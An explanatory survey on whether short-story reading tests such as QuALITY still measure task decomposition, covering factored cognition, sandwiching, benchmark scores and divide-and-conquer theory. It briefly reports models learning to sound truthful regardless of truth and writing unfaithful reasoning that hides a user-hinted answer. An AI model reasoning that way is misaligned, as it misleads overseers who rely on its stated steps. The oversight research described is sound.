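# Long-context language models and short stories as a test of task decomposition

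## Why short stories were used to test decomposition

Researchers in artificial intelligence have used multiple-choice questions about short stories to study whether several workers can share a task that is too large for any one of them. The stories are usually science fiction and run to a few thousand words. Many of the experiments take their stories and questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The workers, who may be people or language models, each see only part of the story, or see all of it for a few minutes, or never see it and rely on someone who has. If they still pick the right answer about as often as a careful reader of the whole story, that is some evidence that people could do or check a large piece of thinking in small parts. The researchers mostly want to know what to do about AI systems whose work nobody can check unaided, and a story that a worker has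 no time to read is a small, manageable stand-in for such work.

### Tokens, context windows and divided work

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. One token is about three quarters of an English word, so a story of 3,000 words is about 4,000 tokens. The model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A model with a window of 512 tokens, which holds fewer than 400 words, can take in the last page of a story, but if the question is about a lie that somebody told on the first page, it can only guess.

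One remedy is decomposition, which means splitting the task into parts, giving each part to a separate worker who does not see the whole, and combining their answers. For a question about a story, ten workers might each read a tenth of the text and note whatever seems relevant, and an eleventh might answer from their notes. This would probably work if the question is which city a character lives in.

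Decomposition looks less promising for a question that *SCROLLS* (Shaham, Segal and colleagues, 2022) picked out of the QuALITY collection. An alien expert frowns horribly at the character Korvin, and the question asks what makes the frown so horrible. The right answer is that the expert's people, the Tr'en, have fifty-eight pointed teeth. But the story gives the number of teeth about 1,400 words earlier, when a different alien smiles, and the reader has to gather from other passages that the expert belongs to the same green species. A worker who sees only the passage with the frown might well choose a wrong option, such as that the expert is signalling to the Ruler that Korvin is lying. The worker who sees the passage with the smile would have to realise that it helps explain a frown in another worker's passage.

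### Factored cognition at Ought

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can break hard thinking in general into small, mostly independent pieces of work. It comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was working on it by 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to find something out, with help from 100 equally capable assistants. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the answers come back at once. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants as well. With 10,000 people on the bottom level, the group works for a total of about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody thinks about anything for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a group could do and which tasks, if any, it could not.

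Decomposition was of practical interest because training a machine-learning system to think carefully requires records of careful thinking. Most careful thinking leaves no record, but people create one when they work in tiny steps with little context. A model can learn to imitate those steps, and many copies of it can then repeat the people's work on a larger scale. Ought took this idea from Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions as they become more capable. In a later tutorial, Ought contrasted process-based systems, in which people supervise the separate steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. Decomposition can therefore be useful even when a single model is just as accurate, because people can inspect the steps.

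One reason to doubt decomposition is that someone who reads a story from beginning to end builds up a sense of its characters that no one would think to write in a note. Much expert thinking may be like that too.

The first trials of task decomposition were inconclusive. In November and December 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, the group worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each participant saw one small workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds, and could pass on part of the problem as a sub-question. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought came to think that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting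 the number of characters going in and out of each workspace would work better. Ought said only that the decomposition hypothesis seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The sessions may not support even that conclusion, because they were practice runs and the questions didn't really need a group, since any participant could have read an SAT passage alone in a few minutes.

### A hard task with a known answer

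Other researchers turned to long texts to study scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker supervisor can reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. Suppose a model recommends one of two drugs, and the only person available to check the recommendation has no medical training. Asking that person which answer sounds better is risky, because developers train models on such ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Decomposition might help, since a layperson may be able to check each small step of an argument without being able to check the whole. Debate might also help, with two capable parties arguing for opposing answers and a weaker judge deciding which is right.

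A test of decomposition needs a task that is too hard for the worker or the judge without it, or else success proves nothing. The experimenter also has to know the right answer to mark the result, so the task can't be too hard for everyone.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea in more detail. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may question it, retrain it or check one of its answers against another, but they get no help from the experts, including anything experts have already written. The experts grade the result at the end. In one example, originally Cotra's, people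 with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone may one day be in with a very capable system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

Good experts are expensive, though, and as Bowman and colleagues admitted, it was not obvious in 2022 that suitable tasks and models existed. A short story provides both experts and novices cheaply, because half an hour's reading is enough to make someone an expert on it, and anyone who hasn't read it is a novice. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) identified two kinds of material on which people cannot readily check an answer, dense technical writing and very long texts,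 and used long texts as their case study.

Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with stories of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, these people correctly answered 48.6% of the multiple-choice questions, which had four options each. Michael and colleagues showed their judges only short quotations from the story, chosen by the debaters. Because the stories are fiction, the judges could not rely on what they already knew. In 91% of the debates, the judge started by giving each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%. Experiments like these also don't need an expert present, because the collection already includes the correct answers.

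A five-minute time limit and a withheld text are both imposed limits, restrictions that the experimenter adds and that the worker or judge would not otherwise face. Such limits can fail to make the task hard enough. One of the five people whom Bowman and colleagues recruited for the stories scored 89% within the five minutes, without help. The researchers suspected that this person was a fast reader, though they could not fully rule out cheating. They excluded the person from the results because someone who can do the task alone does not count as a non-expert.

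Hiding the story creates an information gap, because the judge lacks only something the expert has seen and would catch up by reading it. The layperson with the two drugs also faces a skill gap, because a week with the medical literature might not be enough to learn to tell good evidence from bad. The hope is that methods that work across an information gap will also help across a skill gap, but the design doesn't guarantee that.

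### Building QuALITY

The name QuALITY stands for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!". Pang and colleagues, a group at New York University, began by gathering 381 texts under permissive licences. Of these, 285 are fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and most of that is science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The other 96 are articles from the magazine *Slate* and assorted non-fiction. No text runs to more than 6,000 words. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts were originally much longer, and Pang and colleagues cut them off at a reasonable place, so a fair number of the "stories" stop before their end. The average length is 5,159 tokens and the maximum 7,759. (Those figures come from software that counts words and punctuation marks, so a language model's own count would be somewhat different.)

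To write the questions, Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each read the whole text and wrote ten questions about it with four answer options per question. Pang and colleagues deliberately paid for these full readings. The question writers for NarrativeQA, an older dataset about entire books and film scripts, had worked from summaries, which is far cheaper but produced mostly questions about who and what.

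Each question went through two checks. In the untimed validation, three to five readers read the text and answered all twenty questions about it, which took them most of an hour. They also said whether each question had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues dropped every question without a majority answer and every question that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

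The speed validation was meant to catch questions that were too easy. Five readers first saw the question and its four options for as long as they liked. The text then appeared for 40 seconds, and they could skim it or search it for a keyword. They had 5 more seconds to choose an answer without the text. If most of the five answered wrong, the question went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the total. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that passed the untimed check and that most of the timed readers got wrong, which gave them good reason to write questions that a keyword search wouldn't answer. Fiction seems to have been best suited to such questions, since 54.7% of those about Gutenberg stories ended up in HARD, against 40.0% for the *Slate* articles.

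HARD is a rough category. The skimmers improved with practice, from 39.5% right in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so a question from a late round had to defeat more skilful skimmers to be labelled HARD. A question can also be too hard to answer in 45 seconds without its evidence being scattered across the story. The untimed readers estimated how much of the text each question needed. For HARD questions, 26.1% of their ratings were for a third of the text or more, compared with 21.7% for the easier half. Nearly a fifth of the HARD ratings were for only a sentence or two. The readers disagreed a good deal over these estimates, so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, though, many HARD questions depend on a paragraph or two that a skimmer would miss but that a worker with a tenth of the story and plenty of time might find.

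To measure human performance, Pang and colleagues gave each of 367 questions on 20 of the texts to three new readers. The majority answer matched the recorded answer 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on HARD. These figures measure how often two sets of careful readers agree, since the recorded answers also come from a majority vote. Such figures are treated as the best score a dataset allows, but a program could score slightly above 93.5% without understanding the stories any better than people do.

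### Stories too long for the models of 2021

Pang and colleagues wrote that most of the best models at the time could process only a few hundred words at once. They chose longer texts in the hope that a new benchmark would help to change that. They also had to limit the length because paid readers had to read every text in full, and a person can read a story of 5,000 tokens in less than half an hour. RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and T5, three of the models in the experiments, worked with 512 tokens, about a tenth of the average text. The researchers therefore used software to pick out the sentences that looked most relevant to the question, up to 300 words, and gave the model only those. The best score was 55.4%.

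Some of the difficulty came from the questions, which often ask for an interpretation and would be challenging even for a reader with the whole story. But even a simple question was hard for a 512-token model if the software choosing its extracts had missed the relevant sentence, and that difficulty came more from the limits of 2021 models than from the stories. A wider window did not immediately solve the problem. One model, LED, could take 16,384 tokens, enough for any text in the collection, but it still did worse than most of the short-window models did with extracts. Its effective context length, the length up to which a model still uses its input well, was apparently much shorter than its window. Pang and colleagues suspected that the cause was a shortage of long training examples.

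Context windows then grew quickly. The assistant that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022 could hold one story but not several. A year later, Michael and colleagues had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a window of 32,000 tokens, which could hold about five of their stories. A single model can now read any text in the collection whole.

Anyone who splits a QuALITY story among ten workers now has to compare them with a whole-text reader, a single model that answers directly from the entire text. The gap between that reader's score and the ceiling is the headroom, the most that a better method could gain. Where the headroom is small, researchers can restore the difficulty by imposing a limit on the workers, or they can move to longer books. It remains an open question what a short story can still test about dividing up a task when no model needs to divide it, and how much success under an imposed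 limit shows about tasks that really are too large for any one model.

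## What it takes for a story to be hard enough

How difficult QuALITY is depends on who is taking the test and under what conditions. The question about Korvin and the horrible frown is very hard for a model that can see only a few paragraphs at a time, and for a person with 45 seconds, but someone who has just read the story has a good chance of getting it right.

In a study of decomposition, the most important score is that of a single model reading the whole story, because it determines the headroom. If careful people score 93.5% and the single model scores 80%, a team of workers who each read part of the story can beat it by at most about 13.5 points. If the single model scores 93%, even a perfect team would gain only about half a point, which would be hard to detect.

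This leads to a simple argument that short stories no longer test decomposition:

1. To show that decomposition adds ability, a researcher needs a task on which the whole-text reader falls short.
2. Current models read these stories whole and score close to the ceiling.
3. So the stories leave little room in which decomposition could show a gain.

Published results mostly support the argument that models score close to the ceiling, although they are more mixed than the headline figures suggest. The bigger question is whether added ability is what people want from decomposition.

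### Scores on QuALITY since 2021

In 2021 models scored far below the ceiling. When Pang and colleagues gave models as much of each story as would fit in their input, the best score was 39.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. That score came from Longformer, which could read up to 4,096 tokens, or roughly three quarters of an average story. DeBERTaV3, which reached the record of 55.4% when given extracts, scored 43.3% from the questions and answer options alone, higher than Longformer scored with most of the story.

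Pang and colleagues also tried to estimate the best score possible with extracts. They had the software look for sentences that resembled the correct answer, which no real system could do, and the top score rose to 78.3% on the development set. (The answers to the 2,086 development questions are public, while those to the 2,128 test questions are secret.) Because people still scored 15 points higher, they concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage.

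That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracts of at most 2,000 tokens, about a third of an average story. Software chose the extracts without knowing the answer, and GPT-4o scored 86.4% on the development set. The improvement came partly from a better model and partly from extracts about five times as long. With only 512 tokens, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored between 65% and 67%, about ten points above the 2021 record. Many of the questions seem to need more than a few hundred words of the story but much less than all of it.

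Reading the stories whole became practical in 2023. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 500 of the questions without showing them any worked examples. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which had windows of about 8,000 tokens, scored 89.2% and 84.8%. OpenAI's ChatGPT scored 66.6%, but its window was 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to cut the longer stories short.

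In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reported scores for three Claude 3 models and the older Claude 2 models, each tested with no worked example and with one. Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 89.2% without an example and 90.5% with one. A year later, *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) reported the highest score on a full set of questions for a model given the whole text of each story, 91.2% by GPT-4o on the development set.

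| Model reading the story | Tested by | Questions | Accuracy | Headroom below 93.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer (up to 4,096 tokens) | Pang and colleagues | 2,128 | 39.5% | 54.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | Shaham and colleagues | 500 | 84.8% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | Shaham and colleagues | 500 | 89.2% | 4.3 |
| Claude 2.0, no example / one example | Anthropic | not given | 80.5% / 84.3% | 13.0 / 9.2 |
| Claude 2.1, no example / one example | Anthropic | not given | 82.8% / 85.5% | 10.7 / 8.0 |
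| Claude 3 Haiku, no example / one example | Anthropic | not given | 79.4% / 80.2% | 14.1 / 13.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, no example / one example | Anthropic | not given | 84.9% / 85.9% | 8.6 / 7.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, no example / one example | Anthropic | not given | 89.2% / 90.5% | 4.3 / 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | Laitenberger and colleagues | 2,086 | 91.2% | 2.3 |

These scores are not strictly comparable. One worked example raised Claude 2.0's score by 3.8 points, more than GPT-4o had left to gain. Claude 1.3 also appears to score higher than its successor, Claude 2.0, when neither is given an example, probably because of different prompts and questions more than any real decline.

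The choice of stories matters even more. In Jayraj and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with 2,000 tokens of extracts scored 93.0% on the first 20 texts in the development set (369 questions), 6.6 points higher than the same system scored on the full set. Someone who tested only those 20 texts would conclude that models had no room left to improve and didn't need the whole story. The 20 texts have a slightly smaller share of HARD questions than the full set (43% against 51%), but that would explain less than half a point of the difference, so the texts themselves seem to be easier.

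Few researchers now have a reason to run the newest models on these stories. In *PEEK*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a system that keeps notes on a large body of text while a model answers many questions about it. They tried QuALITY but dropped it because a model could read the whole article again for each question and answer in one pass, so it didn't need the notes. They also said that even small models score over 70%. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and its successors have probably closed some of the 2.3-point gap it left.

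### Why the room disappeared

This did not require anyone to work specifically on short stories. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether benchmarks that researchers associate with AI safety measure anything apart from a model's overall capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a standard statistical technique to combine them into one capability score per model. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

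For QuALITY, the correlation between the two rankings was 88.8%, where 100% would mean identical rankings, and the correlation with the computing power used to train each model was 91.6%. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers also use in oversight experiments, the correlations were lower, at 77.7% and 77.2%. A developer who trains a bigger model for any purpose can therefore expect a higher QuALITY score and less headroom.

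Ren and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that many methods developed for scalable oversight on such datasets are repackaged ways of making models more capable. The correlation alone doesn't show that, because it compares different unaided models, whereas an oversight experiment usually holds the model fixed and tests whether a procedure helps. Ren and colleagues make much the same distinction about the Brier score, a measure of how good a model's probability estimates are. They found that it mostly tracks accuracy across different models, but they accept that it may still be informative for comparing techniques on a single model. The same could be true of QuALITY, as long as the single model's unaided score leaves room for improvement.

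### Divided readers against a single reader

Laitenberger and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether dividing up a short story still helps, because they used GPT-4o for the final answer in every condition. They compared the whole-text reader with two systems that work rather like the ten workers with notes. In ReadAgent, a model splits the text into pages, writes a short gist of each, and uses the gists to choose which pages to reread before it answers. RAPTOR groups related passages and has a model summarise each group, then repeatedly summarise the summaries until a few cover the whole text. For each question, software picks the most relevant passages and summaries from any level.

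Neither system matched the 91.2% that GPT-4o scored by reading the story. The best alternative was also the simplest. It selected relevant passages and gave them to the model in their original order, without gists or summaries. Laitenberger and colleagues think that generated summaries lose information a strong model could have used, and that putting passages out of order also lowers accuracy somewhat.

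A researcher who compared RAPTOR only with other ways of choosing extracts, and not with a model that reads the whole story, could have taken its score as evidence that decomposition makes a model better at these questions. The RAPTOR paper reported 82.6% on the development set with GPT-4 in 2024, which Jayraj and colleagues describe as state of the art at the time. But in 2023, Shaham and colleagues had got 89.2% from GPT-4 by giving it the whole story. The two figures come from different questions, so the real difference may be smaller, but the controlled comparison with GPT-4o also favored giving the model the whole story.

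All of this applies to texts of a few thousand words. With longer material, a single reader can lose its advantage. On the long visual documents in *VELD-QA* (2026), five of nine models did worse when given all the pages than when given only the three that software had judged most relevant.

### How many questions a study would need

Small headroom also makes a gain hard to detect. Suppose that a whole-text reader scores 90%, and that somebody invents a perfect method of decomposition, one that reaches the ceiling of 93.5%. The researcher tests the two on separate samples of 200 questions each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically stray through the luck of the sample, is

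√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.935 × 0.065) / 200) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 points. By the usual convention, a difference has to exceed roughly two standard errors before anyone takes it seriously, which here means 5.4 points. The perfect method can gain only 3.5. The study would miss it about three times in four.

With all 2,128 questions in the test set, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, and the study would almost certainly detect the perfect method. Real methods are imperfect, though, and the study would have only about an even chance of detecting one that made up half the headroom, a gain of 1.75 points.

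A researcher can do better by giving both methods the same questions and looking only at those where they disagree. On 200 questions, the single reader gets 180 right and the perfect method gets 187. If the perfect method keeps all 180 and adds seven more, all seven disagreements favour it, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time. But splitting up the story more likely fixes some answers and spoils others. If it fixes twelve and spoils five, the gain is still seven questions, but luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

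Even these calculations are somewhat optimistic, because they treat every question as independent. Each story comes with up to 20 questions, and a model that misreads the story is likely to get several answers wrong. Scores also vary from run to run. When Jayraj and colleagues ran one method six times on the development set, at a setting meant to minimise randomness, its score ranged from 70.5% to 72.5%. That two-point spread is most of the room for improvement that GPT-4o leaves.

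None of this would have been a problem for a researcher in 2021, when the best system was 38 points below the ceiling. A method that closed half of that gap would have gained 19 points, or around four standard errors if each system were tested on a separate sample of just 200 questions.

### A higher ceiling or a weaker reader

The 93.5% ceiling is uncertain. It comes from 367 questions, so its standard error is about 1.3 points, and the true figure for readers of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 96%. At the lower end of that range, GPT-4o has no room left to improve.

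On the other hand, the best possible score may be well above what three paid readers achieve by majority vote. The readers in that check marked 98.5% of the questions as answerable and unambiguous. If a very good reader could get all of those right, GPT-4o would still have about seven points to gain. Some of those points could probably be gained only by matching the voters' mistakes in the recorded answers. In about 4% of the 7,620 questions that Pang and colleagues started with, the majority's answer differed from the one the question's writer intended.

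The scores may also be inflated. The stories are in the public domain and the answers to the development set have been public for years, so later models may have been trained on both. If so, a score of 91.2% slightly overstates how well a model reads new stories, and a new set of stories of the same length might leave more room for improvement, though it is hard to say how much more without collecting one.

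Restricting a study to the HARD questions doesn't obviously help, because people score lower on those too, at 89.1%. On the 159 HARD questions among the first 20 texts, GPT-4o with 2,000 tokens of extracts got 89.9%, slightly above the human figure. Those texts are easier than average, so models may have more room to improve on the rest of the collection.

A more promising way to restore room for improvement is to use a weaker model, though choosing one deliberately is in effect another imposed limit. Claude 3 Haiku, reading the whole story with no worked example, leaves 14 points to gain. If several copies of Haiku, each reading a part, beat one copy reading everything, that would be a finding about Haiku in the spirit of factored cognition. But anyone who just wanted the right answers could switch to Claude 3 Opus and gain almost ten points without decomposition. The finding would matter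 for stronger models only if the same method also helped them on harder tasks, which we couldn't test with these stories.

### Reasoning that people can check

The argument from whole-text reading assumes that the purpose of decomposition is to raise scores. Ought's case for supervising the process of reasoning did not depend on higher scores, and decomposition may be worthwhile even when it makes the answers slightly worse.

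*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured both sides of that trade-off. The paper studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. These steps are useful to an overseer only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Earlier studies had found that models sometimes write a plausible justification for an answer they chose for another reason, such as a hint from the user.

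The experiment compared three procedures on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. The model was fine-tuned from the same base as Claude 1.3. In ordinary chain of thought, it reasoned freely. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them one by one in the same context. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, it would ask separately when each band formed. In factored decomposition, it wrote the sub-questions and then answered each in a separate context that contained neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. It then answered the original question with the list of sub-questions and answers in its context.

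| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after the researchers planted a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition scored four points lower than the ordinary chain of thought, though it beat the 79.7% that the model scored when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. The other measurements favour factored decomposition, so a study that looked only at accuracy would have missed its advantages. After a planted mistake in the ordinary chain of thought, the model usually gave the same final answer, which suggests that it wasn't relying much on what it had written. With factored decomposition, it changed its answer about a third of the time. It also needed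 to see more of its factored reasoning before it settled on a final answer.

The user's wrong suggestion did less than half as much damage under factored decomposition as under the ordinary chain of thought. This is probably because the suggestion appears next to the original question, and a copy of the model that is asked only when Paramore formed isn't given the suggestion. Chain-of-thought decomposition, which keeps the suggestion in context throughout, did worst on this measure. Separating the copies therefore seems to have helped here more than asking sub-questions did.

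These findings call for caution because Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied only one model and had to infer its faithfulness from its behaviour, with no direct access to how it reached its answers. Following written notes closely is an advantage only if somebody checks them, because the model will also follow a wrong note. None of the four datasets involves a long text. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original context, and this could well happen more often with stories, as the question about the frown suggests.

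A year later, Ren and colleagues were sceptical of this general line of research, complaining that "scalable oversight" increasingly meant feedback on reasoning steps and better mathematics scores, with no specific safety problem in mind. That complaint seems fair for studies that report only accuracy. It applies less to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who measured faithfulness separately and did not base any recommendation on higher scores.

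A similar experiment would be possible with QuALITY, even if a whole-text reader did well on it. Ten workers could each write notes on a tenth of the story. The researcher could then falsify one note, say by giving the Tr'en ordinary teeth, and see whether the final answer changes. A person who had read only the notes and a few of the source passages could try to find the mistake. The whole-text reader's score would still help show how much accuracy is lost by dividing the story. If it scores 91% and the ten workers score 89%, many people would accept the loss in return for reasoning that they can check, but if the workers score 70%, they might not.

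### Claims that the argument leaves alone

The argument from whole-text reading is effective against the claim that dividing a short story among several workers gives better answers than a good current model working alone. Only two or three points are left to gain, so hardly any study could show an improvement, and in the one controlled comparison with GPT-4o, dividing the story gave worse answers.

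Researchers can still use the stories when they don't expect to beat a whole-text reader. They may want to save money. GPT-4o lost about five points when it read roughly a third of each story instead of all of it, which is an acceptable loss for some purposes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tests models on QuALITY questions without giving them the text, so the score depends on what a model already knows about the story. How well the same model would do with the text doesn't matter for that test.

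The same goes for experiments in which the worker may read only a small part of the story, or the judge may read none of it. The five-minute readers in the study by Bowman and colleagues would have been just as far from the ceiling if a model elsewhere had scored 100%. Researchers need to justify the limit itself in those experiments, since they could have removed it by giving people more time.

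## When splitting a text beats reading it whole

GPT-4o answers questions about a 5,000-token story best when it reads the whole story, but this can't be true for texts of every length. A text of ten million tokens doesn't fit into its context window, so it has to be split. At much shorter lengths, the model may already read so poorly that ten workers, each reading a tenth of the text, would do better. The crossover length is the length beyond which splitting gives better answers. If it were only slightly above the length of a QuALITY story, a somewhat longer story could still show a benefit from decomposition. If it is in the hundreds of thousands of tokens, short stories are far shorter than the texts for which splitting helps.

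### How much of its window a model can use

An advertised context window of a million tokens means only that the model will accept that much text. Its effective context length has to be found by testing the model at different lengths.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks about real documents in English and Chinese, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens long. MiniMax-Text-01, which has the largest context window of the 46 at 4 million tokens, scored 45.0 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 49.4 with a window of 128,000 tokens, even though the researchers had to cut the middle out of the longest documents to make them fit.

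Most models did worse as the documents got longer, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for the best models, length up to 256,000 tokens is no longer the main difficulty. They may slightly underestimate the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of five models that drafted the questions, and the human annotators looked for questions that at least one of the five had got wrong. Questions about short documents therefore had to be hard for some reason other than length, which would narrow the gap between scores on short and long documents.

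The type of task affected Gemini's performance more than length did. All the models Chen and colleagues compared scored 7 to 11 points lower when they had to combine evidence from across a document than when one passage was enough.

Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, found a much wider spread between tasks. They used inputs of at most 128,000 tokens, although the models had windows of 300,000 to 10 million. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the best on average, got 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels right. Another task was to reproduce one item from a long conversation, such as the sixth riddle about cars that the user had asked for. GPT-4.1 scored 0.214 out of 1 on this, and no model scored above 0.256. A model clearly doesn't have one effective context length for every purpose, but Mai and Attia didn't run shorter versions of the tasks, so their results don't show how much of the failure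 was due to length.

All of these models have successors by late 2026, which probably make better use of long inputs.

### Where a divided reading loses the answer

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) formally analyses when splitting a text helps. In its set-up, a model called the aggregator answers from the workers' notes.

Let S be the score of an answer, on a scale from just above 0 to 1, and y\* the right answer. Let a\* be the best notes the workers could possibly write, given that each sees only one piece and must keep to a fixed format, and let â be the notes they actually write. Finally, let h\* be an ideal aggregator and h the real one. The fidelity of the whole system, ρ, is its score divided by the score of the right answer. It breaks down into a product:

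S(h(â)) / S(y\*) = [S(h\*(a\*)) / S(y\*)] × [S(h(a\*)) / S(h\*(a\*))] × [S(h(â)) / S(h(a\*))]

or ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model).

The system can get the question about Korvin and the horrible frown wrong at any of these stages. If each note is limited to one sentence, even the best notes might have no room for the aliens' teeth, and no aggregator could recover the answer, which lowers the task term. If the notes include both the frown and the fifty-eight teeth but the aggregator doesn't connect them, the aggregator term is lower. If a worker misreads the passage and leaves the teeth out of a note that had room for them, the model term is lower.

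Products are awkward to compare, so Xu and colleagues take logarithms. They define the loss as L = −ln ρ. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

L(system) = L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model).

Suppose the three fidelities are 0.95, 0.96 and 0.90. The system keeps 82% of the ideal score. The losses, measured as negative natural logarithms, are 0.051, 0.041 and 0.105, for a total of 0.197. Over half of that total comes from the workers' mistakes, so improving the workers would help more than improving the aggregator.

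The results of splitting also depend on the instructions each worker gets. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks is to find, for example, the second-smallest number in a long list. Take the list 3, 9, 12, 4, 5, 20 and give each of two workers three numbers. If both follow the original instruction, they report 9 and 5, and the right answer, 4, is lost. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the aggregator receives 3, 9, 4 and 5 and can find the 4. Xu and colleagues had a separate model, the planner, rewrite the instructions in this way, which produced better results than giving the workers the original task unchanged.

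The decomposition of the loss into three terms is true by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel. It helps sort failures, but the terms can't be measured directly from a test result, since that would require perfect notes and an ideal aggregator. Xu and colleagues inferred them, mainly by changing the size of the pieces and observing how the score changed.

### The argument for a crossover

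Their main theoretical result does make a prediction. It rests on two assumptions:

1. The single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, T. However large a constant c we choose, the loss eventually exceeds cT.
2. The pieces have a fixed size, and the loss that each one adds, including its share of the cost of combining the notes, stays below some constant.

The number of pieces is proportional to T, so by the second assumption the loss from splitting is at most some constant times T. By the first assumption, the single reader's loss must eventually exceed this bound. So beyond some length, splitting always has the lower loss, even if the workers are weaker models than the single reader.

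The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. There is some evidence for the first assumption. GPT-4o, given the whole list in the number-finding task, scored 0.67 at 1,000 tokens, 0.63 at 32,000, 0.54 at 64,000 and 0.33 at 128,000. The loss added since 1,000 tokens was 0.06, 0.22 and 0.71 at the three longer lengths, so it more than tripled each time the length doubled, whereas linear growth would only have doubled it. But when GPT-4o had to look up the value for a given key, it scored 1.00 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, so there was no loss and no sign of a crossover.

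The first assumption, that loss grows faster than linearly with length, can't hold at every length on a multiple-choice test. A reader who has understood nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, which puts the loss at about 1.39. Because the loss levels off there, the argument can at best apply to a limited range of lengths.

The second assumption, that the task term grows no faster than the number of pieces, seems more doubtful for stories. If the answer depends on how passages in each piece relate to passages in all the others, the number of relationships grows with the square of the number of pieces, and notes of a fixed length might lose more and more of them. Even where both assumptions hold, the loss from splitting keeps growing, so both methods could score poorly by the time splitting scores higher than reading the text whole.

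### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues sort long-text tasks into three regimes. In the trivial regime, neither splitting nor length does much harm. In the "brain fog" regime, the text is so long that a single model makes errors when it reads the whole thing, and splitting helps. In the "silo effect" regime, the task depends so heavily on connections between pieces that splitting prevents a correct answer, however good the models reading the pieces are.

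They then ran six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table gives two models' scores with the text read whole and with it split. For splitting, it shows the best result among seven piece sizes, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Task (measure) | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key (accuracy) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
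| Find the kth largest or smallest number (accuracy) | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
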